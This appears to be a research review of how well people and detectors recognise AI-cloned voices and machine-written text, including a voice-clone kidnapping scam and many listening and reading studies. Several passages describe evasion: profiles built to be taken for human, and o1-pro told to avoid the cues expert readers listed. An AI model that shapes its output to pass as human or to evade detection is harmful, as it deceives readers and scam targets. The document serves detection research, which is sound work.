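# Human judges paired with AI detectors: spotting synthetic speech and text made to persuade

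## What does it mean to spot synthetic persuasion, and how is success measured?

Synthetic persuasion is AI-produced speech or text meant to change what someone believes or does. Examples include cloned voices on phone calls, machine-written product reviews and machine-written political messages. People can try to recognise it unaided, rely on a detector (a program that scores how likely an item is to be AI-made), or consider the detector's verdict before making their own judgement. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but the results are hard to interpret without knowing what counted as success in each test.

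*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, received from an unknown number in May 2026. A man said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and he played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. He asked whether anyone was with her, told her not to speak and ordered her out of the house. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. The caller had promised to release the daughter at a grocery store. When she did not appear, Del Mastro phoned her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

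### Provenance, truth and steering

The call raises three separate questions. The first is provenance, whether a person or an AI model produced the voice. The second is truth, whether anyone has kidnapped the daughter. The third is steering, whether and how the caller is trying to push the listener into doing something.

In Del Mastro's case the voice was a clone, the story was false and the caller was pushing her hard, but these three features can occur separately. A good mimic could have run the same scam without AI. A woman who has lost her voice to illness might use a clone of it to phone her mother and say she will be late, and that message would be synthetic, true and harmless. A real kidnapper with a real hostage would be telling the truth in a human voice while applying intense pressure. The deception ended when one phone call showed that the story was false, so Del Mastro never had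 to settle whether the voice was a clone.

In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue against proposals to label AI content on the grounds that even perfect detection would not show whether a message is accurate or manipulative, or whether its sender means well. That seems logically right, though knowing that a message is synthetic is sometimes strong evidence about whether it is true. If a caller claiming to be your daughter turns out to be using a cloned voice, the story is probably false too. But learning that an essay on tax policy was machine-written tells you very little about whether its claims are correct.

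People do not reliably separate the question of whether content is AI-generated from the question of whether it is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 participants social media posts with pictures, so the result concerns images and not speech or text. Participants who saw "AI-Generated" labels on the synthetic pictures rejected more of the false claims that came with those pictures, but they also believed fewer of the true ones and fell for more false claims that came with human-made pictures. They seem to have treated the labels as evidence of whether the claims were true.

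Most recognition experiments test only provenance. The online listening game in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) is typical. A participant hears one clip, which is genuine half the time, replays it as often as she likes and chooses "real" or "fake". Nobody in the game asks her for money or pretends to be a relative. A perfect score would show that she can tell human speech from machine speech, but not whether she could resist a cloned voice that begged her for help.

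A few studies test more than whether people can spot AI origin. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, gave 504 people news fragments with separate sliders for origin and truth. Accuracy was 58.4% for AI origin and 68.1% for fake content. Truth judgments got worse over a long session while origin judgments held steady, an exploratory finding that fits the idea that these are different skills. Neither slider measures whether a message changed the reader's opinion, which an experimenter has to test separately. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) did so and found that naming an AI as the author made almost no difference to how persuasive the messages were.

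### What a detector outputs

A detector takes a recording or a passage of text and returns a score, with higher scores meaning "more likely AI-made". The vendor or the user picks a threshold, and the detector labels an item "synthetic" if its score reaches that threshold. For example, a voicemail that scores 0.7 is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.8.

A detector can miss a synthetic item or raise a false alarm by flagging a genuine one. As Jabarian and Imas (2025) explain in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, raising the threshold for a flag reduces false alarms but can increase misses, and lowering it does the reverse. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. A bank that responds to a flag by calling the customer back can tolerate many more false alarms than a university that responds with a disciplinary hearing. Jabarian and Imas suggest that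 users first choose the highest share of genuine items they will accept being flagged, say 0.5%, then set each detector's threshold to meet that cap and compare how much synthetic text each one catches.

No threshold removes both errors as long as some items could have come from either source. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, works through the ideal case for text. Imagine a detector that knows exactly how likely every possible essay is under human authorship and under AI authorship, and suppose that the two sources are equally common. Its average error is then

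½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (the two sources produce the same texts with the same probabilities) to 1 (no text could come from both). With a TV of 0.9, the best conceivable detector still gets 5% of essays wrong. Better software can approach that floor. Getting below it takes more evidence, such as a longer passage.

A detector's score is easy to misread. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" might be a percentile, a similarity measure or the estimated share of sentences that look machine-written. An instructor will probably take it as a 98% chance that a machine wrote the essay. Jabarian and Imas add that commercial detectors do not share a scale or disclose their thresholds to users, so a 0.9 from one product may not mean the same as a 0.9 from another.

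### Skill and leaning

Two rates describe the performance of any judge, human or machine. The hit rate is the share of synthetic items the judge correctly calls synthetic. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items the judge wrongly calls synthetic. Overall accuracy combines the two, so it doesn't show how often the judge makes each kind of error.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, pulls them apart again. It assumes that each clip leaves the listener with some impression of fakeness, stronger on average for synthetic clips, and that the listener says "synthetic" once the impression passes a certain line. That line is the human counterpart of a detector's threshold. The theory gives one number for how well the listener separates the two kinds of clip (sensitivity, d′) and another for where the line sits (the criterion, c):

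d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell synthetic items from human ones. A c of 0 means the judge favors neither answer, a negative c means the judge leans toward saying "synthetic", and a positive c means the judge is reluctant to say it.

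Take three invented listeners, each of whom hears 100 synthetic and 100 genuine clips.

| Listener | Synthetic clips called synthetic | Genuine clips called synthetic | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 30 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Ben | 95 | 55 | 70% | 1.52 | −0.89 |
| Carla | 45 | 5 | 70% | 1.52 | +0.89 |

All three are right 70% of the time. Ben and Carla hear the difference between real and synthetic speech better than Ana does, but they are no more accurate because Ben suspects nearly everyone and Carla suspects almost no one. If either used a neutral threshold, they would be right about 78% of the time without hearing the difference any better. Ana needs better evidence, whereas Ben mostly needs to be less suspicious. He would have quickly hung up on Del Mastro's caller, but he would also hang up on many real relatives.

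Real judges show the same pattern. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared language models on deciding when to use a software tool. Two models had almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but one rarely used the tool and the other used it most of the time. Among people, a few tips can shift the leaning. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), participants who received tips on spotting fakes did better on the fake faces and worse on the real ones, apparently because they called more faces of both kinds fake. The tips would have looked successful if only the hit rate had been reported.

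Calculating d′ and c can also change how a headline result is interpreted. Müller and Choong compared their listeners with a group from 2021. Accuracy on fake speech had barely changed (72.9% then, 71.2% now), while accuracy on real speech had dropped from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people have become more sceptical but are no worse at hearing the signs of synthesis. However, listeners who had only grown more suspicious would also have caught more fakes, and these listeners did not. Calculated from the pooled rates, d′ falls from about 1.21 to 0.92, while c moves only from 0 to about −0.10. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different clips, but it suggests that the newer clips were harder to tell apart and that listeners also leaned somewhat further towards "fake".

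### When synthetic items are rare

Hit rates and false positive rates are measured on items whose origin the experimenter already knows. Someone looking at a flagged call doesn't know its origin and has to judge how likely the call is to be synthetic. That likelihood depends on the base rate, the share of all calls that are synthetic.

Suppose that 2% of calls are synthetic and that a detector has a 95% hit rate and a 5% false positive rate. Out of 10,000 calls, 200 are synthetic and the detector flags 190 of them. The other 9,800 are genuine, and it flags 490 of those. That makes 680 flags, of which 190 are correct, or about 28%. In general, with base rate b, hit rate H and false positive rate F,

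share of flagged items that are synthetic = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F].

Schnell runs the same detector on student essays. If 1% of the essays are AI-generated, only about 16% of the detector's flags are correct, compared with 95% if half the essays are AI-generated.

When fakes are rare, the false positive rate matters far more than the hit rate. If the detector in the example caught every synthetic call, the share of correct flags would rise only from 28% to 29%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.5%, with the hit rate unchanged, would make about four in five flags correct.

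An unflagged call looks much more reassuring, since only 10 of the 9,320 unflagged calls are synthetic. But that count assumes the detector flags 95% of synthetic calls, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that a negative result does not rule out content from a generator new to the detector.

The same article calls accuracy on balanced tests a poor guide to use in the field, as the example shows. The detector is correct on 95% of the 10,000 calls, but a useless detector that never flagged anything would be correct on about 98%.

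Nobody knows the base rate for phone calls. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, judge that AI use in scams and fraud is well documented but that systematic data on its prevalence remain limited. Arshad cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance in which 12% of reported scams involved AI or a deepfake. That figure is a share of scams, not calls, and it leaves out cases where the victim never noticed the AI. The relevant base rate also depends on the situation. It is presumably much higher than 2% among calls in which a sobbing relative needs money wired abroad within the hour.

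### A person and a detector together

A person who sees the detector's verdict can make two new errors. They can follow the detector when it is wrong (overreliance) or reject it when it is right (underreliance).

Experimenters often measure overreliance and underreliance by having people answer twice, before and after seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses such a scheme from Schemmer and colleagues. A listener who correctly calls a clip genuine, then changes her answer after seeing a mistaken "synthetic" verdict, has over-relied. One who wrongly calls a clip genuine and sticks to his answer after seeing a correct "synthetic" verdict has under-relied. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) instead describes overreliance as accepting incorrect advice, which seems to include people who had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. The two-answer scheme counts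 only those who switched, so overreliance rates from different studies may not be comparable.

Other studies skip these categories and measure only the pair's accuracy, which can be compared with that of the person alone or the detector alone. A pair that is more accurate than either one alone shows complementarity.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives an example in which success depends on whether the combination is compared with people alone or with the AI alone. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. The combination was therefore 14 points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. In a bird-identification task with the same design, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. This is complementarity,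 because the combination was more accurate than either alone.

Each comparison suits a different decision. A platform deciding whether to give its moderators a detector needs to compare moderators who have the detector with moderators alone. If it is deciding whether to let moderators overrule the detector, it needs to compare them with the detector alone. When the detector is good, the comparison with people alone is easier to pass, because judges can pass it by copying the detector. A participant who copied the AI on every hotel review could have expected to score 73%, more than the average for people who used their own judgment.

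Experiments often don't compare a human-AI pair with whichever of the two does better alone, which is a harder test than comparing the pair with the human alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results on people working with generative AI across many kinds of task, and only 171 of them included a measurement of the AI working alone. Across all the results, people did better with the AI than without it, but in those 171, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

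## How well do people recognise synthetic speech unaided?

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers in which 86,155 participants tried to tell synthetic media from genuine media. Average accuracy was 62.1% for audio, 52.0% for text and 55.5% across all media. Guessing would give about 50%.

The preprint of this meta-analysis was titled *As good as chance*, which is right in a narrow statistical sense because the interval around the audio figure, 38% to 83%, includes 50%. But the interval also includes very good performance. The audio figure rests on only eight results, and such a wide interval suggests they differ a lot, so the average is a poor guide to any particular kind of voice or listener.

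Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, reviewed 12 listening studies and found a similar spread. Five reported accuracy between 60% and 80%, and one reported 42% among university students. In another, people who heard a clone of a professor they knew recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. That figure covers synthetic clips only, so it isn't comparable with the chance level of 50%, because a listener who rarely answers "fake" can score that low and still hear some difference. Much of the variation seems to come from the voices themselves, since the choice of speech generator alone can change average accuracy by up to 20%.

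### From laboratory voices to commercial clones

In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested 529 people on English or Mandarin speech, using a text-to-speech model that is now old. Each language had a single speaker, a woman reading generic sentences. People who heard one clip at a time caught 73.0% of the fakes and recognised 67.8% of the genuine clips, with no difference between the languages. Half of the participants first listened to five clips they knew were fake, which helped only slightly.

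Other participants in the same experiment heard each sentence twice, once from the woman and once from the model, and picked out the fake 85.6% of the time. Choosing between two clips is easier than judging one, but that explains only part of the improvement. The single-clip results imply a d′ (how well listeners separate the two kinds of clip) of about 1.07. From that, signal detection theory predicts about 78% accuracy with two clips (the area under the bell curve to the left of d′/√2). The rest of the gain presumably came from hearing the real speaker say the same words, which someone answering a scam call can't do.

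Commercial cloning has since made the task harder. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people, using only each person's answers to two prompts. The same service was used for a robocall in January 2024 that imitated President Biden and told Democrats not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. When 300 listeners judged single clips, they recognised 60.8% of the clones as AI and 67.4% of the genuine voices as real. That is better than guessing, but the implied d′ is only about 0.73.

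Recognising a voice as synthetic is a different task from noticing that it isn't quite the person it imitates. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 other listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. They did not mention AI, so the listeners were in a position closer to that of someone answering the phone. The median listener accepted a clone as the real speaker in 83% of pairs. For pairs of different people with similar voices, the median rate of "same" answers was 11%, so listeners were not simply saying "same" to everything.

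Clones fooled listeners less often in *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a newer and much larger experiment that collected 124,876 same-or-different judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners took a clone for its source speaker in 59% of responses. But they also matched two real recordings of one speaker only 69% of the time, whereas Barrington's median listener did so every time. Tang and Groh took their recordings from interviews and podcasts, so a speaker could sound quite different from one to the next, while Barrington's speakers all recorded themselves through the same web application. The gap between clones and genuine recordings, only ten points in Tang and Groh's data, is probably more informative than either percentage.

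This evidence applies only indirectly to Deborah Del Mastro, who heard what she took to be her daughter crying, because the listener did not correctly name the speaker in about 78% of Tang and Groh's trials. People match familiar voices more accurately than unfamiliar ones. A mother might notice things about a clone of her daughter's voice that a stranger would miss, but the case of the cloned professor is a reason not to count on it.

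### Have listeners become more sceptical?

Müller and Choong collected 35,532 judgments on 138 speech systems from 1,768 players of their online game. They compared these players with the 472 players of an earlier version, described in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021). The earlier version used 13 speech systems, all from ASVspoof 2019, a public benchmark for detectors.

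Listeners' accuracy on fakes had hardly changed, but their accuracy on real speech had fallen by 8.6 points. Müller and Choong attribute the fall to growing suspicion of all recordings, and suggest that the main danger of synthetic voices may be that people lose trust in real ones.

The pooled rates only partly fit that interpretation, because sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.21 to 0.92 while response bias (c) shifted only slightly towards "fake", from 0.00 to −0.10.

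If players had kept their 2021 sensitivity and only become suspicious enough to reject 35.9% of real clips, as the 2026 players did, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%. If sensitivity had dropped to 0.92 while players stayed neutral, they would have been right on about 68% of clips of each kind. By this reckoning, poorer discrimination accounts for about five of the 8.6 points lost on real speech, and suspicion accounts for the remaining three or four. Accuracy on fakes looks stable because players heard less of a difference but said "fake" more readily, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

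Even this smaller shift towards suspicion may not reflect a change in the public, because the real clips came from different collections. In 2021 they came from ASVspoof 2019, and in 2026 they came from three other sources, including a corpus of speech "in the wild". If the newer real clips sound stranger or noisier, people would reject more of them without having become more distrustful.

The players also differed in how much practice they had. The 2021 analysis left out anyone with fewer than ten rounds, while the 2026 analysis required only five. The average player completed about 32 rounds in 2021 and about 20 in 2026. Since players improve over the first 20 rounds or so, some of the fall in d′ could be due to more beginners in the 2026 analysis. Müller and colleagues also gave overall human accuracy as 80% in 2021, but Müller and Choong give 72.8% for the same numbers of players and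 rounds, and the difference is unexplained. If the higher figure is right, the decline was steeper than Müller and Choong report.

Other experiments also test the claim about trust. Gohsen and colleagues asked 30 people to tell four well-known newsreaders from their clones. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played ElevenLabs clones and genuine voices to 172 people aged 18 to 30. The table compares these experiments with the ones above. Its d′ and c values are calculated from each experiment's average rates.

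| Experiment | Fakes called fake | Real speech called real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 game, as reported by Müller and Choong | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Mai and colleagues, single clips | 73.0% | 67.8% | 1.07 | −0.08 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.73 | +0.09 |
| Gohsen and colleagues | 63% | 70% | 0.86 | +0.10 |
| Ivory and colleagues | 51.4% | 56.5% | 0.20 | +0.06 |
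| 2026 game, Müller and Choong | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.92 | −0.10 |

Listeners in the three other experiments from 2025 and 2026 leaned slightly towards "real". So did the 54 Spanish and Japanese listeners whom San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues tested in *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (2025). They were right 59.1% of the time and did better on authentic speech. If trust in recorded speech had broadly collapsed, we would expect at least some of these groups to lean towards "fake". The game may make players more suspicious by revealing the answer after every clip, since a player who has just been fooled has a reason to say "fake" next time. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mai and colleagues gave none and their listeners also leaned towards "fake".

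The loss of sensitivity looks better supported, because it also appears when Müller and Choong's results are split by type of speech system. Players caught 85.9% of the fakes from ASVspoof 5, a newer edition of the benchmark. They caught around 75% from an older generation of text-to-speech systems, 65.9% from systems that produce speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces text, and 61.3% from commercial services. Given the players' overall false positive rate, d′ was about 1.44 for ASVspoof 5 and 0.65 for the commercial voices. The average across 138 systems therefore overstates how well people detect commercial voices, which are the easiest for a scammer to buy.

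Müller has a stake in the finding that commercial voices are the hardest to spot. He works at the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC and at Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices and whose voices were in the commercial group. But Barrington's and Ivory's groups found ElevenLabs clones at least as hard to spot, and Müller and Choong have published the individual judgments, so others can check them.

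### What makes synthetic speech easier or harder to spot

Practice with feedback helps somewhat. In the 2026 game, accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% among people who had played more than 15. Part of that difference may come from weaker players giving up, as only 136 people were still playing by round 50. Dropout is less likely to explain the 2021 result, because that analysis followed only people who completed at least 20 rounds. Their accuracy rose from 67% in their first ten rounds to 80% and then levelled off. The smaller gain in 2026 might mean that newer voices leave less for a listener to learn.

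Background makes little consistent difference. Native English speakers had a small advantage in 2021 and no significant one in 2026. Accuracy fell with age in 2021 but showed no meaningful trend in 2026, when the analysis covered ages 18 to 49. People who rated themselves as IT experts had no advantage in 2021 but scored about four points higher than everyone else in 2026.

The kind of speech has a clearer effect. Barrington's listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. Their clips averaged only about five seconds, compared with 40 seconds for the Biden robocall, so the results may underestimate how well people can recognise synthetic speech in a long message. Ivory's participants heard even shorter clips, averaging 2.75 seconds, and could play each one only once, which may partly explain why their d′ was so low.

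San Segundo and colleagues varied speaking style as well as language, using audiobooks and interviews. Asked to explain their choices, listeners mostly mentioned intonation, rhythm, pauses, breathing and laughter, and much less often individual speech sounds. People don't necessarily know which of these cues work. In Ivory's experiment, people who said they relied on inflection were more likely to call a voice real but no more likely to be right, while those who said they listened for breaths were slightly more accurate.

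Most experiments let people concentrate fully on the voice, which a frightening phone call does not. To add some distraction, Gohsen and colleagues had participants watch a stream of digits while listening and press a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Accuracy was 66% with this second task and 68% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Nineteen of the 30 participants found the listening task no easier without the digits, so the second task probably demanded little of them, and it is a weak substitute for the distress of a real call.

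Accuracy rose to 75% when the same people heard the newsreaders over news footage. It is unclear whether the footage helped, because the videos always came last, after 48 clips of practice, and each person judged only eight of them. Gohsen and colleagues found no significant improvement earlier in the session, which makes practice a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

#### Partly synthetic speech

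A forger may only need to change a few words in a genuine recording. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, studied such edits by asking 47 people to mark the parts of a recording that sounded artificial. They used five genuine recordings, five fully synthetic ones and ten that mixed the two, and scored each in 0.2-second windows.

Participants marked 29.3% of the synthetic windows in mixed recordings but only 8.3% of windows in fully synthetic ones. They wrongly marked 3.6% of windows in genuine recordings as synthetic. The genuine parts of a mixed recording seem to give listeners something to compare the synthetic parts with. That would fit Mai's experiment with paired clips, where hearing the real speaker made the fake easier to pick out.

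Erscoi and Kinnunen conclude that their listeners detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance levels, but this doesn't mean that people thought the speech was human. The 8.3% is the share of the recording that people marked, and someone who heard a single odd word and correctly concluded that the whole recording was fake might have marked only that word. The combined verdict classed a recording as fully synthetic only if marks covered more than 70% of its length. All five synthetic recordings fell short, so it classed them as partly synthetic. Listeners therefore noticed something wrong but underestimated how much of the recording was fake. They also rated the synthetic voices as worse in quality than the genuine ones.

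The same experiment varied what people were told about the recordings. Some participants read that they were evaluating a promising new technology, others that a malicious actor was targeting the platform's users. On half of the trials, the recording was labelled as coming from a verified source, whether or not it was genuine. Neither the framing nor the label had a reliable overall effect on accuracy. With 47 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants also knew throughout that they were looking for fakes, which probably made the label less reassuring.

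#### Faces, voices and confidence

A person who is good at spotting synthetic faces may be no better than average with voices. When Ivory and colleagues tested the same people on both, the average d′ was 0.85 for faces and 0.20 for voices, and scores on one task explained only about 2% of the variation in scores on the other. One explanation is that people detect fakes by noticing flaws, and that synthetic faces and voices have few flaws in common. In this experiment, attention to overly smooth skin was associated with better performance on faces, and attention to breathing with better performance on voices. Practice at one task might not help with the other.

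I would not put much weight on the missing link, however, if the alternative is a weak general skill.

Each person heard only 20 genuine and 20 cloned voices, so chance alone would give the d′ scores a standard deviation of about 0.4. The actual figure was 0.45, so most of the differences between listeners were probably noise, which would hide a modest link with performance on faces even if one existed. Still, a platform that needs moderators for audio should test them on audio.

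People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have judged a voice correctly. Ivory and colleagues measured how well confidence separated people's correct answers from their mistakes, on a scale where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. The average was 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices, even though people were about equally confident in both tasks. Gohsen and colleagues found that more confident answers were more often correct, but the link was weak and statistically significant only when people were also watching the digits.

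### Speech that is meant to persuade

Most of the clips described so far were neutral sentences or answers to harmless questions. Two experiments used material closer to synthetic persuasion, but they tested whether people could recognise a fake, not whether the message changed anyone's mind or behaviour.

In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) report five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants, mostly using speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In the first, 501 people judged whether 32 speeches were real or fabricated. They were right 57% of the time from a transcript, 64% from silent video, 81% from audio and about 86% from video with sound. Another 41,313 people who found the experiment online did somewhat worse, scoring 43% from transcripts, 74% from audio and about 82% from video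 with sound. In both groups, people could tell little from the words alone, and hearing the voice accounted for most of the improvement between transcripts and video with sound.

The 81% for audio is much higher than the results for ordinary cloned voices, and it probably doesn't apply to such voices, because most Americans have heard these two men speak for many hours. In a later experiment with video, people caught 83% of fabricated presidential speeches when a voice actor supplied the audio, but 72% when a text-to-speech system did.

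Groh and colleagues also varied the share of speeches that were fabricated, from 20% for some participants to 80% for others. This had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, which is mildly reassuring for settings where fakes are rare. But 20% is still far more than most people meet in daily life, and the participants knew they were supposed to look for fakes. Ivory and colleagues suspect that people without such a warning do worse than experiments suggest.

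*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 listeners on the openings of scam calls. Two men and two commercial AI voices read the same four scripts, about bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize, in both a calm and an urgent tone. Listeners identified the source correctly 37.5% of the time. They could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong, so 50% is not the right comparison, although the paper describes the result as worse than chance. The estimate of d′ is more informative. It was close to zero, which suggests that listeners could barely tell the two kinds of voice apart, but it comes from very few people and only four voices.

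The listeners' explanations show that a scammer could easily exploit what people expect of a human voice. Many took pauses and filler words as signs of a person, but the researchers had written the same "ums" into the scripts for both the men and the AI voices. Some listeners ignored the sound and reasoned that banks often use automated callers, so a call from a bank was probably AI. Cybersecurity training did not seem to help. The nine listeners who had taken part in an awareness programme identified an average of 6.4 of the 16 clips correctly, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

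## How well do people recognise machine-written text unaided?

Text gives people fewer clues than a voice does. In the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, average accuracy for text was only 52.0%. But a few readers do far better, and people who chat with an AI for several minutes usually recognise it.

### Why most readers are close to guessing

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or a language model had written self-descriptions of the kind found on dating, home-rental and freelance sites. Some came from real profiles and others from language models that predate ChatGPT. In the three main experiments, readers identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers (51.6%) or giving them immediate feedback (51.2%) did not improve accuracy.

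Readers did, however, agree with one another slightly more often than expected by chance, so they must have been relying on some of the same ineffective cues. To identify these cues, Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made readers suspect AI with the features that AI-written profiles actually had.

| Feature of the profile | What readers took it to mean | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
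| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | A person |
| Long words or rare word pairs | AI | A person |
| First-person speech or family topics | A person | Neither |
| Greater length or a focus on past events | A person | Neither |

Family words were about as common in the synthetic profiles as in the real ones, so a paragraph about raising two daughters is not good evidence of a human author. Trusting a warm, personal profile is an understandable mistake because a language model has no family, but the model learned to write from people who do.

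Readers also made too little use of the cues that worked. Repetitive profiles were 47% more likely to be synthetic, but readers were only 8% more likely to call them synthetic. Jakesch and colleagues had a separate group mark profiles that seemed repetitive or nonsensical. A rule that classified every marked profile as synthetic would have been right 58.8% of the time. This is only slightly better than the readers who were trying to spot AI did, so bad cues are probably only part of the explanation. The rest is that the synthetic and human-written profiles were very similar.

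Readers' mistakes are predictable enough for a deceiver to exploit. Jakesch and colleagues trained models on readers' judgments, then used the models to put together synthetic profiles that readers would take for human. Readers called 65.7% of these profiles human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles people had written. At those rates, someone judging equal numbers of each would be right 43% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

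In *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), Hancock says that people are generally bad at detecting deception because they trust by default. Trust doesn't seem to explain readers' mistakes here, since they doubted nearly half of the genuine profiles.

Knowing the subject may not help either. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, gave introductions from 30 journal articles on healthcare simulation (training clinicians with simulated cases) to five specialists in that field. Some introductions were the originals, some were originals that GPT-4o had edited lightly or heavily, and some GPT-4o had written from bullet points or from the title alone. The specialists picked the right one of these five categories 19% of the time, while guessing would give 20%. When they judged an introduction entirely human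 or entirely synthetic, they were usually wrong, calling 13 of 18 fully human introductions fully synthetic and 10 of 13 fully synthetic ones fully human. Five raters are too few to show that specialists in general tend to mistake each kind for the other.

### Readers who are rarely wrong

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found five people who were much better at recognising machine-written text. The researchers hired readers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and tested them in rounds of 60 articles. Half of each round came from American newspapers and magazines, and an AI wrote the other half to the same titles and subtitles. Readers explained every answer in a paragraph and never learned whether they were right.

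Russell and colleagues first tested five readers with varied backgrounds. Four rarely or never used AI for writing, and they caught 56.7% of the synthetic articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which implies a d′ of roughly 0.1. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and was almost perfect. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience, who all did about as well on the same articles. These five experienced readers averaged a hit rate of 92.7% and a false positive rate of 3.3%, which implies a d′ of about 3.3, compared with 1.2 for players of the 2021 listening game.

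The five readers then judged another 240 articles, for a total of 300. The new synthetic articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with an extra round of paraphrasing, and o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model that was new at the time. For the final round, Russell and colleagues paid the readers to list the clues they looked for, then instructed o1-pro to avoid them. The majority vote was still right about all 60 articles in that round. Across all 300 articles, it misclassified only one, an earlier o1-pro article that it labelled as human-written.

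Individual readers were less reliable. Their reported error rates correspond to 12 to 64 mistakes each, with an average of 28. The reader who made 64 mistakes caught nearly all the machine-written articles in the first three rounds, but then caught only five of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the 30 that o1-pro wrote to evade detection. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both.

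The vote did better because the five rarely made the same mistake. If their errors had been independent, their individual error rates would have produced about one wrong vote in 300, which is what happened. They also looked for different things. One noticed names (an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles), another asked whether the quotations sounded like real speech, and a third concentrated on how well the article flowed.

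Vocabulary was the most common clue, appearing in 53.1% of the explanations, followed by sentence structure (35.9%), grammar and punctuation (24.8%), originality (23.7%) and quotations (22.3%). The inexperienced readers also looked at vocabulary, but they suspected any fancy word, whereas the experienced readers knew which words AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". This knowledge sometimes misled them, because human journalists also write "crucial".

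These results show that some people can do the task very well, but not how many. Russell and colleagues recruited people who resembled one top scorer, rather than sampling frequent AI users at random. All four recruits succeeded, which suggests that the skill isn't very rare among people who edit AI text for a living. But the material also suited them. It consisted of professionally edited American nonfiction, and even an article of a few hundred words contains far more evidence than a text message or a product review.

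The skill may also go out of date, so people who learned to spot text from the models of 2024 may have to keep relearning it. One reader's hit rate fell from 96.7% on text from GPT-4o to 80% on text from Claude, apparently because this reader relied heavily on vocabulary and didn't know which words Claude overused.

The vote raised no false alarms on 150 human-written articles, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%, which would be a serious problem wherever synthetic articles are rare.

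### What feedback changes

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary readers can learn to recognise machine-written text. They showed 255 Czech speakers pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. Both passages continued the same text, one written by the original author and the other by GPT-4o. Some participants were told the answer after every pair, and the others only at the end.

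Readers picked the human passage 55.5% of the time without feedback and 65.1% with it. As with voice clips, pairs are easier to judge than single passages, so these figures would correspond to about 54% and 61% on single passages. The figure without feedback is close to what Jakesch and colleagues found. The figure with feedback is an average over the whole session, including the early pairs. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% per trial. Taken at face value, that trend means readers went from barely better than guessing to roughly 75% correct by the end.

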